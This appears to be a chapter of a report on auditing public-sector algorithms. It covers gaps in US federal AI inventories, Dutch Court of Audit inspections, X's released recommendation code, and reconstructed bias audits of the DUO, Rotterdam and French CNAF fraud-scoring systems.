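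In 2024 the VA listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results, medications and social history, and said that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic features and personal information blank. Nothing in the inventory suggests that the system had changed.

Agencies also sometimes reversed an answer. The Interior Department changed its answer from yes to no for 52 linked uses when asked whether they had an authority to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. The department may have changed its approval process or just read the question differently.

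The inventories provide little data for tracking safeguards over time. The question of whether the agency had done an impact assessment was mandatory in both years for only 26 linked uses. Nine of them had an answer in the first year but not in the second, and none had an answer only in the second.

### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. Agencies also had to update their public inventories to reflect this. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

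The VA filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses. It moved four more back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. Das and colleagues had found 94 deployed VA uses with no answer about potential impacts in OMB's consolidated file, so these were probably the same systems. If so, the VA had closed many of the gaps in that file, and probably many of those behind Brookings' 85 percent, on its own website around the deadline. Das and colleagues point out more generally that readers of the consolidated file can't tell an unanswered question from an update that is still to come.

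The Environmental Protection Agency instead relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products at a national laboratory. These changes may be sensible, since office software is an odd fit for the high-impact category. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

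Besides retiring Hurricane Score in its July update, DHS moved a border agency tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "presumed" without giving a reason. It also erased the safeguard answers it had published for the tool. It deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant in use by customer-service staff since December 2024, instead of marking it as retired. FedScoop identified these changes by comparing the new list with the one from January. An auditor who had only the July version wouldn't know that the AskTSA entry or the erased answers had existed.

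The same update corrected the entry for an AI translation tool for immigration interviews. DHS had listed the tool in January as not yet deployed, but the July version gives June 2025 as the date ICE began using it. An entry marked "pre-deployment" is therefore weak evidence that nobody was using the system at the time.

Agencies may remove more uses from the high-impact class in the next release. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

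### Inaccurate totals and missing years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed an earlier round of inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, and GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. Some lacked required items such as the stage of development, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

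The total of 1,200 is well above the 710 entries in the 2023 release. Federal use of AI is unlikely to have shrunk by 40 percent in a year, so agencies probably changed what they reported. NASA's figures also suggest that reporting changed. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in GAO's count, yet it disclosed only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the latest jump came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development, not from any major change in use.

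Even the total for a single year can vary. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported growth of 105 percent from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings reported growth of 69 percent, which is consistent with a 2024 total of 2,133, the number of entries in the file that Das and colleagues used. An auditor who cites a total needs to record which version of the file it came from.

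The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory on 12 March 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reports that the agency adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials believed they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, because they hadn't asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. By 2024 they had an internal list of 21 uses, and the agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but that inventory never appeared.

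When GAO asked why, officials couldn't explain. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left. The inventory the SBA finally published lists seven early-stage projects from 2025. A business owner whose loan application the fraud system flagged in 2021 would not find that system in any inventory the agency has published.

GAO recommended written procedures for reporting, and the SBA agreed. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

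### Using the inventories as evidence

An inventory entry is a dated statement by an agency about its own system, so it is strongest as evidence of what the agency knew or acknowledged. The 2024 entry for Hurricane Score proves that DHS recognised bias as a possible source of error by then. If DHS later told a court that nobody had considered the risk, the entry would contradict it. The VA also can't easily deny that it described race or ethnicity as a feature of its care score in 2024, even though the 2025 entry is blank.

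Linked entries are also evidence that use continued. Of the 584 linked uses that agencies reported as deployed in 2024, 450 were still deployed in 2025. But an agency might have paused any one of these systems for months between the two reports, or replaced its model while keeping the old title. The inventories have no field for a model version or a threshold. They also can't show whether Hurricane Score affected a particular person in 2021, or how often it was wrong.

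Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a visible revision history and a stated reason for every reclassification. The government may already have some of this information. Agencies that remove identifiers from their public lists are still supposed to send them to OMB, so an auditor with access to those submissions might be able to follow a renamed system without guessing from its title.

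## What inspectors find in documents and code

An auditor can learn from an inventory that a system exists and which organisation runs it. To learn how the system works and who can change it, the auditor has to see the files and talk to the staff. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) did this in 2022 for nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using.

### How the Court inspected nine algorithms

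For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), auditors at the Algemene Rekenkamer looked for algorithms that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and that they thought organisations were most likely to be using badly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques, from decision trees to image recognition. Because they picked risky systems, the results don't show how common the problems are across the Dutch government.

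Every algorithm also had to be in use, which ruled out two systems the auditors had originally selected. One was a model that the Dutch benefits agency had used from April 2013 to July 2020 to pick applications for manual checks. The data protection authority had already found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Because the model was no longer in use, the inspection did not cover its seven years of past decisions.

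The auditors worked from a list of 63 risks, each paired with a question and grouped under governance, model and data, privacy, or IT management. One risk is that nobody can find out when someone changed the algorithm, and the matching question is whether the organisation keeps logs. Other questions ask whether it withdraws access rights when an employee leaves, and whether someone tests and approves each change to the code. These controls also matter for later audits, because an archived copy is weak evidence of what was running if anyone in the office could have edited the model without leaving a trace.

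Each organisation had to explain, with supporting documents, how it limited each risk. The auditors read the documents, interviewed staff and asked to see things during the interviews. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then discussed the ratings with the whole team. An ineffective safeguard left a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. The organisations could respond and send more documents before the ratings became final. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the most important points.

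| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBR (driving licences) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| CJIB (fines) | Adds names and addresses to traffic offences recorded by number plate | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Passed |
| RVO (business support) | Rates the risk of applications for pandemic aid | Failed, mainly on IT management |
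| Toeslagen (benefits) | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| SVB (social insurance) | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several points |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several points |
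| RvIG (identity data) | Helps check photos for identity documents | Failed on several points |

The auditors could usually see the models and understand roughly how they worked. Seven of the nine models were technically simple, but four of those seven still failed the audit. The most common problem was that organisations couldn't show who had access to the algorithm and its data.

| Norm | Result across the nine |
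|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Many organisations had set one |
| Regular review of risks and performance | Organisations paid less attention to this |
| Recorded agreements with suppliers | Missing at both organisations that had outsourced their algorithm |
| Complete processing of cases | Some didn't compare inputs with outputs and trusted that errors would trigger a warning |
| Checks for bias | Missing in most cases |
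| Variables that could lead to discrimination | None at six; two needed such data to establish entitlement; one didn't know |
| Data-protection impact assessment | Seven had one; the police and RvIG did not |
| No unnecessary data | Most had taken measures; the police had collected nationality but didn't use it in calculations |
| Public privacy policy | Often present, but usually without details of specific algorithms |
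| Access, change control and backups | In order at three organisations, inadequate at six |

The auditors also studied how officials used one algorithm, RVO's model for pandemic aid. The model approved low-risk applications automatically, and businesses had the money within five days. It sent the others to an official with points to look out for, and never rejected an application by itself. An auditor could not have known from the model alone that every rejection involved a person.

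### Missing documents and missing practices

When auditors don't find a document, the organisation may never have done the work, may have done it without keeping a record, or may have a document the auditors haven't seen. The draft of the 2022 report stated that RvIG had no public privacy policy. RvIG then showed that it had one, and the auditors deleted the passage.

RVO staff used experience from earlier applications to improve new versions of the model, but there was no adequate record of this. There was also no analysis of the differences between what businesses had applied for and what they received. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that nobody could tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications, though this doesn't mean that the decisions were wrong.

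The police case is different because the auditors had evidence besides the missing impact assessment. They found that the police had collected nationality data the algorithm didn't need, which is the kind of problem such an assessment should catch.

An auditor can often check a current practice directly, for example by comparing the accounts that can edit the code with a list of current staff. Past practices are much harder to check. Suppose a benefits office let only two careful employees change its fraud model in 2018 but kept no log. The practice was sound, but by 2026 the office can't prove it, and the auditor can't rule out an unauthorised change.

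The Dutch state secretary for digitalisation asked technology and privacy officers at the responsible ministries whether the six failed algorithms could stay in use during repairs. Their assessments satisfied the state secretary, so the algorithms stayed in use. These assessments are weaker evidence than a second inspection, because the officers worked for the ministries responsible for the systems. Several of the inspected organisations rejected some or all of the findings, and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

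### The Dutch Customs algorithm

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) used the same list of norms to inspect Dutch Customs, and published the inspection in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026). Customs uses an algorithm to find shipments of strategic goods that may need a licence. The strategic goods in this inspection were military goods and "dual-use" goods, such as advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

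The algorithm is a set of risk profiles, which are fixed rules that don't learn from data. A profile checks details in a customs declaration, such as the code for the type of goods and the countries of the sender and recipient. If a declaration matches a profile, Customs calls this a hit and normally orders an inspection. Customs has thousands of profiles, including hundreds for strategic goods, and writes and maintains them itself. The auditors therefore didn't have to deal with a complicated model or an outside supplier.

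Customs couldn't show whether the profiles worked. The auditors examined a few closely, and most of these had no hits or only one in 2024. Another profile had been set up incorrectly, so all but one of its hits were invalid, and the valid one led to no findings. A further profile had 31 hits, and Customs said some were justified. It was generally unclear whether an inspection had followed a hit and what the inspectors had found.

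Customs had a written procedure for evaluating profiles using inspection results. But in the evaluations the auditors saw, staff had mainly counted hits and inspections and had not looked at what the inspectors found. An auditor who had read only the procedure would have got the wrong impression. The number of inspections could also be misleading, since Customs carried out 500 more than agreed in 2024. Better records would still contain little information about shipments that no profile selected, unless Customs also inspected some of these at random, as tax agencies do with some returns.

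The auditors checked 50 risks. Customs met none of the norms for IT management, which covered access rights, separation of duties, passwords, security, change control, logging and backups. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that nobody could trace who had changed the algorithm or when.

In the same report, the Court separately found that Customs couldn't show which safeguards it had against digital threats. The Court noted that this didn't necessarily make its systems insecure, because Customs relies heavily on the Dutch tax authority's IT services. The risk profiles may likewise have some protection that Customs couldn't document.

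The tax authority has 23 different procedures for managing software changes, and staff don't always record their tests. The Court criticised its change management for 2020 to 2022, considered the problem solved in 2023, and found shortcomings again in 2025. A good result in one year therefore doesn't show that the controls worked in the years before or after it.

### Staff losses at the US tax agency

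In March 2026 GAO reported on AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, using the agency's internal inventory, which is more complete than the public one. The internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, compared with ten in the agency's first inventory in August 2022. Sixty-five of the 126 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research projects.

Part of this growth came from the late discovery of older systems. The IRS had started 43 uses before August 2022 but didn't add them to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. GAO also found 62 entries with at least one problem:

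- More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.
- Almost 10 percent of entries lacked a status, such as active or paused, or a stage of development.
- At least 10 percent didn't name every unit involved.
- Two systems in operation had no start date.

Some information was wrong as well as incomplete. In autumn 2024 GAO found incorrect deployment dates that the IRS was using to schedule its reviews, and the agency corrected them. One entry covered a model that the IRS had developed to choose tax returns for research audits, but two other units had since begun using it to select taxpayers for audits based on risk. GAO wanted separate entries, but IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. GAO's approach is better for a later auditor because a single entry can hide when the model began to affect a new group of taxpayers.

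The IRS stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because it no longer had enough staff. The team that maintains the inventory had lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. The research and analytics unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, most of them directly involved in designing, developing or overseeing projects. Three directors of groups that supported AI across the agency had also resigned.

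A third of the agency's 126 AI uses began before June 2022, including two that date from 2008. GAO didn't examine older models separately, so its evidence about them is indirect. Officials said the remaining staff could have trouble finding out whether a particular use was active, paused or cancelled. If that is hard for current projects, finding out why someone chose a model's features in 2008 will probably be harder, unless that person wrote down the reasons.

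Fewer staff also means fewer tax audits, and officials warned that the IRS might not have enough audit results to retrain its models. An auditor of an old model also needs those results to check whether its predictions were right. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a full quality check of inventory entries and a plan for filling gaps in AI skills.

### Contracts and access to suppliers' records

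About 80 percent of the uses in the IRS inventory involved a contractor in some way. An agency that buys a system may have no right to the supplier's documents, test results or old model versions unless the contract grants one. The supplier may refuse to hand them over, or may have deleted them.

An outside company developed and maintained the algorithm that RvIG used to check photos for identity documents, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. RvIG therefore didn't know which variables the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. The Algemene Rekenkamer warned that the software might reject photos of people of a certain nationality more often than others. It had no evidence that this was happening, but RvIG couldn't rule it out.

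CJIB, whose algorithm passed the audit, also depends on another organisation, the Dutch vehicle authority, for the names and addresses it uses for traffic fines. But it has a written agreement on the quality of that service and regularly monitors availability, performance and disruptions.

In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The sample was too small and selective to represent the whole government, but two purchases by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show how contract terms can restrict an agency.

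FEMA couldn't share a disaster damage assessment model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. For a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, it used an existing contract to save time. That limited the terms it could add, and officials said they couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Neither case involved an auditor's request for records, but an auditor's access would also depend on the contract's terms.

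Most of the agreements GAO reviewed in depth were for services, so the supplier may keep the model. If the invented benefits office had bought fraud scores as a service in 2016, it would have no copy of the model to give an auditor.

Under purchasing guidance that OMB issued in April 2025, agencies generally have to include contract terms on intellectual property and government data, and they should tell suppliers in advance what documentation a high-impact system requires. All 44 agreements in GAO's sample are older than this guidance. Systems that have been in use for years are therefore the most likely to have contracts without such terms.

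An agency may not know that a supplier uses AI. IRS officials said they had been unaware that ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI in its service. By May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. Officials pointed out that a keyword search could miss some systems, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants without naming the technology.

### What X's published code shows

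Some of these barriers disappear when a company publishes its code. The social media platform X released much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023 and a major update in 2025. It said in 2023 that independent outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how much of the system an outsider can inspect.

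The release has about 615,000 lines of code, so the researchers used X's public statements to list the important components instead of reading the code from beginning to end. They then started at the finished timeline and worked backwards. For each component, they checked that the current system could reach it, then traced the information it used until they found the source or reached code that depends on something X didn't publish.

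The reachability check mattered because the release still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer uses. That code includes 36 references to settings that would have looked like dead ends without the check. An auditor who skipped it could describe parts of a system that X had already replaced.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
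|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts a reputation score to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not necessarily the values in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | The request to an outside service or model | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
| Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

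Inspectors can learn how the parts of the system fit together by reading its code. The timeline starts with about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from accounts the system selects based on the user's interests and interactions. Machine-learning models predict how the user will respond to each post, filters remove some posts, and the software mixes the rest with advertisements. The code also shows that the system now uses Grok for moderation, labelling and ranking.

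Inspectors can learn much less from the code about what any user saw. The researchers found 13 dead ends in the running system, including missing models, services, lists of labels and settings. The components that select posts for removal and rank the rest are in the two classes that are hardest to inspect.

Inspectors can see a rule in the code and still not know what result it produces. X's published code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can use a different value in production. Suppose such a post has a score of 10 before the reduction, and a post from a followed account has a score of 6. A factor of 0.75 reduces the first post's score to 7.5, so it still ranks higher, but a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 5, so it ranks lower.

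The original scores come from models whose weights X did not release, so outsiders can't calculate them. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even if X published the weights and settings today, they would describe only the current system.

The public code also lacks the dates of changes. X published the 2025 update as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Comparing the two versions shows what X changed, but not when each change reached users. Someone whose posts suddenly lost readers in the spring of 2024 can't tell from the release which version of the system was ranking them.

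## Audits rebuilt from surviving data

Unlike X's published code, records of individual cases can show what a system did to people. Outsiders have partly rebuilt such records for three European systems used to detect fraud or overpayment: a risk profile at DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency; a machine-learning model in the city of Rotterdam; and a risk score at CNAF, the French family-benefits agency. The DUO auditors got furthest because they could follow students from the score to the home visit and the appeal.

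### How DUO chose students for home visits

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and some claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that more than 350,000 students received a score.

The profile consisted of fixed rules and did not learn from data. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first report by a Dutch non-profit organisation that tests algorithms for bias, gives the formula:

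Risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table of the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, and generally gives more points to younger students and those living near their parents. R3 can add points when DUO's information about the student's age doesn't match the municipal register.

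Suppose two students of the same age live equally far from their parents, so R2 is 60 and R3 is 0 for both. The one on a low-level vocational course scores 72 and the one at university scores 48. DUO treated scores of 60 and above as high risk, so only the vocational student is considered high risk.

DUO staff picked students for home visits by hand from a list for each region, working roughly from the highest score down. They skipped couples, single parents and, after 2013, residents of student houses. They had instructions to look for certain living situations, such as an address near the parents or too little floor space for the number of residents. An outside firm made the visits. DUO then decided whether the student had misused the grant, and the student could object.

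### Which DUO records survived

In 2023, journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau asked lawyers about student clients whom DUO had accused of misuse. Of 376 such clients, 367 had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, so the figure could not show how DUO had treated students in general. DUO stopped using the profile that year and commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate.

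The auditors read the documents DUO supplied and asked for more several times, until they had just over 125. They also held two workshops with staff who had worked on the checks, and a session with the specialists who ran DUO's data warehouse. DUO had set up this database in 2010 to analyse possible selection criteria, and it still held the scores and outcomes from 2014 and 2019.

The model was the best preserved of the five records an audit needs, since the auditors had the complete scoring tables. They also had the input values and later outcomes for the years they studied. The link between score and action survived in part. The data recorded whom staff had selected but not why, and the auditors struggled to establish exactly how staff worked through the lists. The history of changes was also partial. It showed, for example, that DUO considered revising the profile in 2015, when most students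 in higher education lost the grant, and decided against it.

Little information survived about the reasons behind the profile. DUO had set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but nobody had documented where that group came from or how the analysis worked. The auditors could not check whether staff had picked those students by hand, which could have carried an existing bias into the profile through the weights.

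The auditors also could not tell whether DUO had given them every relevant document. They found no sign that DUO had been aware of a risk of indirect discrimination. But Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes a report stating that it was known in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". An auditor who relies on the documents an agency hands over can easily miss such a warning.

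An error in the surviving data was discovered in February 2024, after an earlier version of the report had come out. The data warehouse team had supplied files that should have covered only January 2014 and January 2019 but also contained data from 2013 and 2018. The auditors redid the analysis.

### What two random samples could show

DUO and the central government's audit service had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much money the state was still losing. Neither the profile nor the staff had influenced who was selected, so the samples could also show whether the profile's criteria were related to misuse.

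The two samples contained 387 and 293 students, of whom about 3.6 and 3.8 percent had misused the grant. For each pair of categories, such as university and low-level vocational education, the auditors tested whether the difference in misuse was larger than chance would explain. Age made no clear difference, and education made a clear difference in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance was the only criterion with reasonable support, because some distances were linked to misuse in both years.

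Home visits under the normal process found misuse in 38.9 percent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 percent in 2019. These rates were about ten times the rate in the random samples, so DUO called the process effective. But these rates reflect the profile and the hand selection together, and they depend on what DUO accepted as proof of misuse.

The auditors also compared each group's average score with its chance of a visit. In 2014, students living in the same postcode area as their parents, but at a different address, had 3.7 times the average score and 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. This is probably because distance counted twice, once in the formula and again in the instructions to staff.

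### How the auditors measured migration background

The journalists had raised the question of migration background, but DUO had no data on it. Algorithm Audit asked the national statistics office, CBS, for data on individual students but had not received any when the first report came out.

The auditors decided against using public figures for each postcode area because students often differ from the other residents. For example, if 40 percent of an area's residents had a migration background and DUO visited ten students there, the auditors would have had to assume that four of the ten had one. The consultancy PwC did use postcode figures in a separate study for the education ministry. It could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases equally.

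In May 2024 CBS supplied counts for groups of students instead, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed them. The method had four steps:

1. DUO sent CBS its data on the students, including their scores, visits and objections.
2. CBS combined these with its own data on where the students and their parents were born.
3. CBS counted how many students of each origin were in each group, such as "high risk and selected for a check". It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for very small groups.
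4. The auditors used the counts to compare the groups at each stage of the process.

CBS did this for 1,401 groups over five years. Nobody at DUO or Algorithm Audit learned the origin of any individual student. The tables are public and the auditors published their code, so others can repeat the last step.

"Non-European migration background" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Students whose grandparents migrated count as Dutch, because CBS doesn't track them separately.

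In 2014, 248,650 students received the grant, and 22 percent of them, or about 54,700, had a non-European background. The profile rated 42,800 students as high risk, and 36 percent of those, or about 15,400, had a non-European background. So the profile rated about 28 percent of all students with a non-European background as high risk, twice the rate for students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Share with a non-European background, 2014 | Share with a non-European background, 2019 |
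|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | About 39% |
| High risk under the profile | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Received a home visit | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| DUO found misuse | 86.3% | 75.8% |

The largest jump in both years came when staff selected students by hand. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin in 2014, and 3.6 times as likely in 2019. Among students the profile had rated high risk in 2014, the ratio was still 5.5. The auditors found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, though the lists showed students' names. They considered the working instructions a possible cause but did not investigate how the difference arose.

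The profile disadvantaged students with a non-European background without using origin as a criterion. In 2014 they made up 63.3 percent of students in low-level vocational education and 13.2 percent of those at university. They were also more likely to live near their parents. They were older on average, which helped them because the profile gave younger students more points, but this did not cancel out the effect of education and distance.

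In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. Many had been born abroad and had parents whose address DUO did not know, so the profile put them in a separate "unknown" category. The profile's effect therefore changed over the years even though DUO kept the same formula, and an auditor with only the 2019 data might have cleared the profile.

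### Did the groups differ in misuse?

In 2014, students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether these students misused the grant more often, and attributed the large number of findings in this group mainly to excessive checking.

Excessive checking explains why there were so many findings, but not why DUO found misuse at a higher rate in one group. By the published counts, it found misuse in about 60 percent of its 2014 visits to students with a non-European background and in about 17 percent of visits to everyone else. Actual misuse may have differed between the groups, staff may have chosen the other students less accurately, and inspectors may have been quicker to see misuse in one group. The auditors could not examine the visits for bias, but according to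 the report quoted by Erasmus Magazine, DUO itself had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' findings.

The random samples avoided selection bias, but they contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to compare students by origin. Solving the problem of selective labels in this fraud system would have taken a much larger random sample in 2014.

### A second audit without data on origin

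Holstege and colleagues later used the DUO data to test a method for auditors who have no information on origin. Their software starts with all students in one group. It finds the group in which risk ratings vary most, splits it in two according to the students' characteristics, and repeats this until the groups would become too small. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data to check that the differences between groups were not due to chance.

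For 2014 the software produced three groups, after the researchers had left out 34,050 students with an unknown risk.

| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

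The last column is an estimate because the researchers had no data on individual students' origin either. They knew from CBS what share of students had a non-European background for each of 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and used the weighted average of these shares for each group. If a group had 3,000 students from a combination where the share was 60 percent and 1,000 from one where it was 20 percent, the estimate would be 50 percent.

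The match with the earlier audit is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that the profile used. It was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents had high scores. Only the CBS figures connected this group to migration. Holstege and colleagues describe the method as a starting point for human experts and say that it can't establish discrimination on its own. Without similar figures from a statistics office, an auditor would learn which students the system treated differently but would still have to find out their backgrounds.

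### What happened after the DUO audits

DUO's director-general and the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, when the first report came out. After the second report, the minister told parliament that the bias seemed to have been even more pronounced than the government had thought, according to Advalvas, VU Amsterdam's magazine. In November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated European data protection law, according to *Netherlands*, an item from the legal news service DataGuidance.

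The education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, then concluded that courts would probably disregard the evidence from home visits, because DUO had used a discriminatory process to select the students. A court in Overijssel had already refused to accept such evidence. The cabinet decided to reverse every financial measure DUO had taken under the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* put the cost at €61 million and the number of eligible students at more than 10,000.

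The audit's group counts can show that DUO checked one group too often, but not which of its members DUO would have left alone under a fair process. The government avoided this problem by reversing all the measures, so it will also repay some students who really did live with their parents.

DUO began the repayments in September 2025. Boomsma's *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a parliamentary motion of 16 April, mentions a government plan to pay €2,000 in damages to students who had been fined. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026), a new checking process was still in development in June 2026. Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026) reported that a state commission on discrimination advised the government that same month to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

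### Rotterdam and CNAF

DUO invited its auditors in, but journalists had to request Rotterdam's model under freedom of information law. The city had used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, and its partner WIRED published their reconstruction in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

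The journalists obtained the model and the data the city had used to train it, which came from 12,707 earlier investigations. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, and used 315 pieces of information about a person. These included age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. No one could have worked out the effect of each item by reading the trees, so the journalists entered a person's details, noted the score, changed one detail and ran the model again. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score.

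The tests could not identify the people whom the city had investigated because of their scores. The training data don't identify them either, because they describe investigations from before the model was in use. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own court of audit criticised the risk of biased results, so the journalists were examining a system that was no longer in use.

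CNAF has scored recipients of French family and housing benefits since about 2010, and more than 32 million people live in the households it covers. The score runs from 0 to 1, and households with high scores are more likely to face a check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, asked for the source code and received two old versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. CNAF refused to release the version then in use, arguing that people could use it to avoid checks.

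The French model was much simpler than Rotterdam's. It gave each of a few dozen characteristics a weight, added up the weights and converted the total into a score. La Quadrature du Net had the weights, so it didn't need anybody's personal data. It invented typical households, calculated their scores and published the results in November 2023. The score was raised by a low income, unemployment, minimum-income benefit, high rent relative to income, and working while receiving a disability allowance.

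Having two versions let the group check whether these effects outlasted an update. But the invented households could not show how many real households had each combination of characteristics, or how often CNAF checked them. CNAF has defended the score as a way to find payment errors as well as fraud, and says that a person carries out each check. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

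| | DUO | Rotterdam | CNAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as used | Complete formula and tables | Model file | Code and weights of two old versions |
| Inputs at the time | Yes, for the years studied | Training data only | None |
| Link from score to action | Who was selected, but not why | None | None |
| Later outcomes | Visits, findings and objections | Results of investigations before the model | None |
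| History of changes | Partial | Not reconstructed | Two versions with their periods of use |
| Substitute for missing records | Group counts from CBS | Altered personal details | Invented households |
| Question the auditors could answer | At which stage did the groups' chances diverge? | Which details raise a score? | Which characteristics raise a score, and did an update change that? |
| Question out of reach | Did misuse differ by origin? | Whom did the city investigate because of the model? | How often did CNAF check each kind of household? |

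With only the formula, which was all La Quadrature du Net had, the DUO auditors could have found the bias in the profile but would have missed the larger bias in the manual selection.

### How anonymised data limit an audit

Agencies often have good reasons not to give outsiders full personal records. They can instead remove some of the data, replace them with artificial records, or release only totals. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to see how much these restrictions reduce an audit's accuracy. They used two models, one that predicts whether people will reoffend and another that predicts health insurance coverage. The simulated auditor measured whether the model treated two groups differently.

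Zaccour and colleagues compared three levels of access: totals only, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. They found that reducing or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error in the auditor's results. An agency can therefore hand over thousands of records in good faith and still mislead the auditor. They also warn that organisations could deliberately release poor data to look cooperative while hiding a disparity.

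Audits of limited data are least reliable for small groups. If an agency releases a sample of 1,000 people and 3 percent belong to a minority, the auditor must estimate how the system treats that minority from 30 people. Artificial records can make this worse, because the software that generates them may leave out unusual cases, and members of minorities are more likely to be among them.

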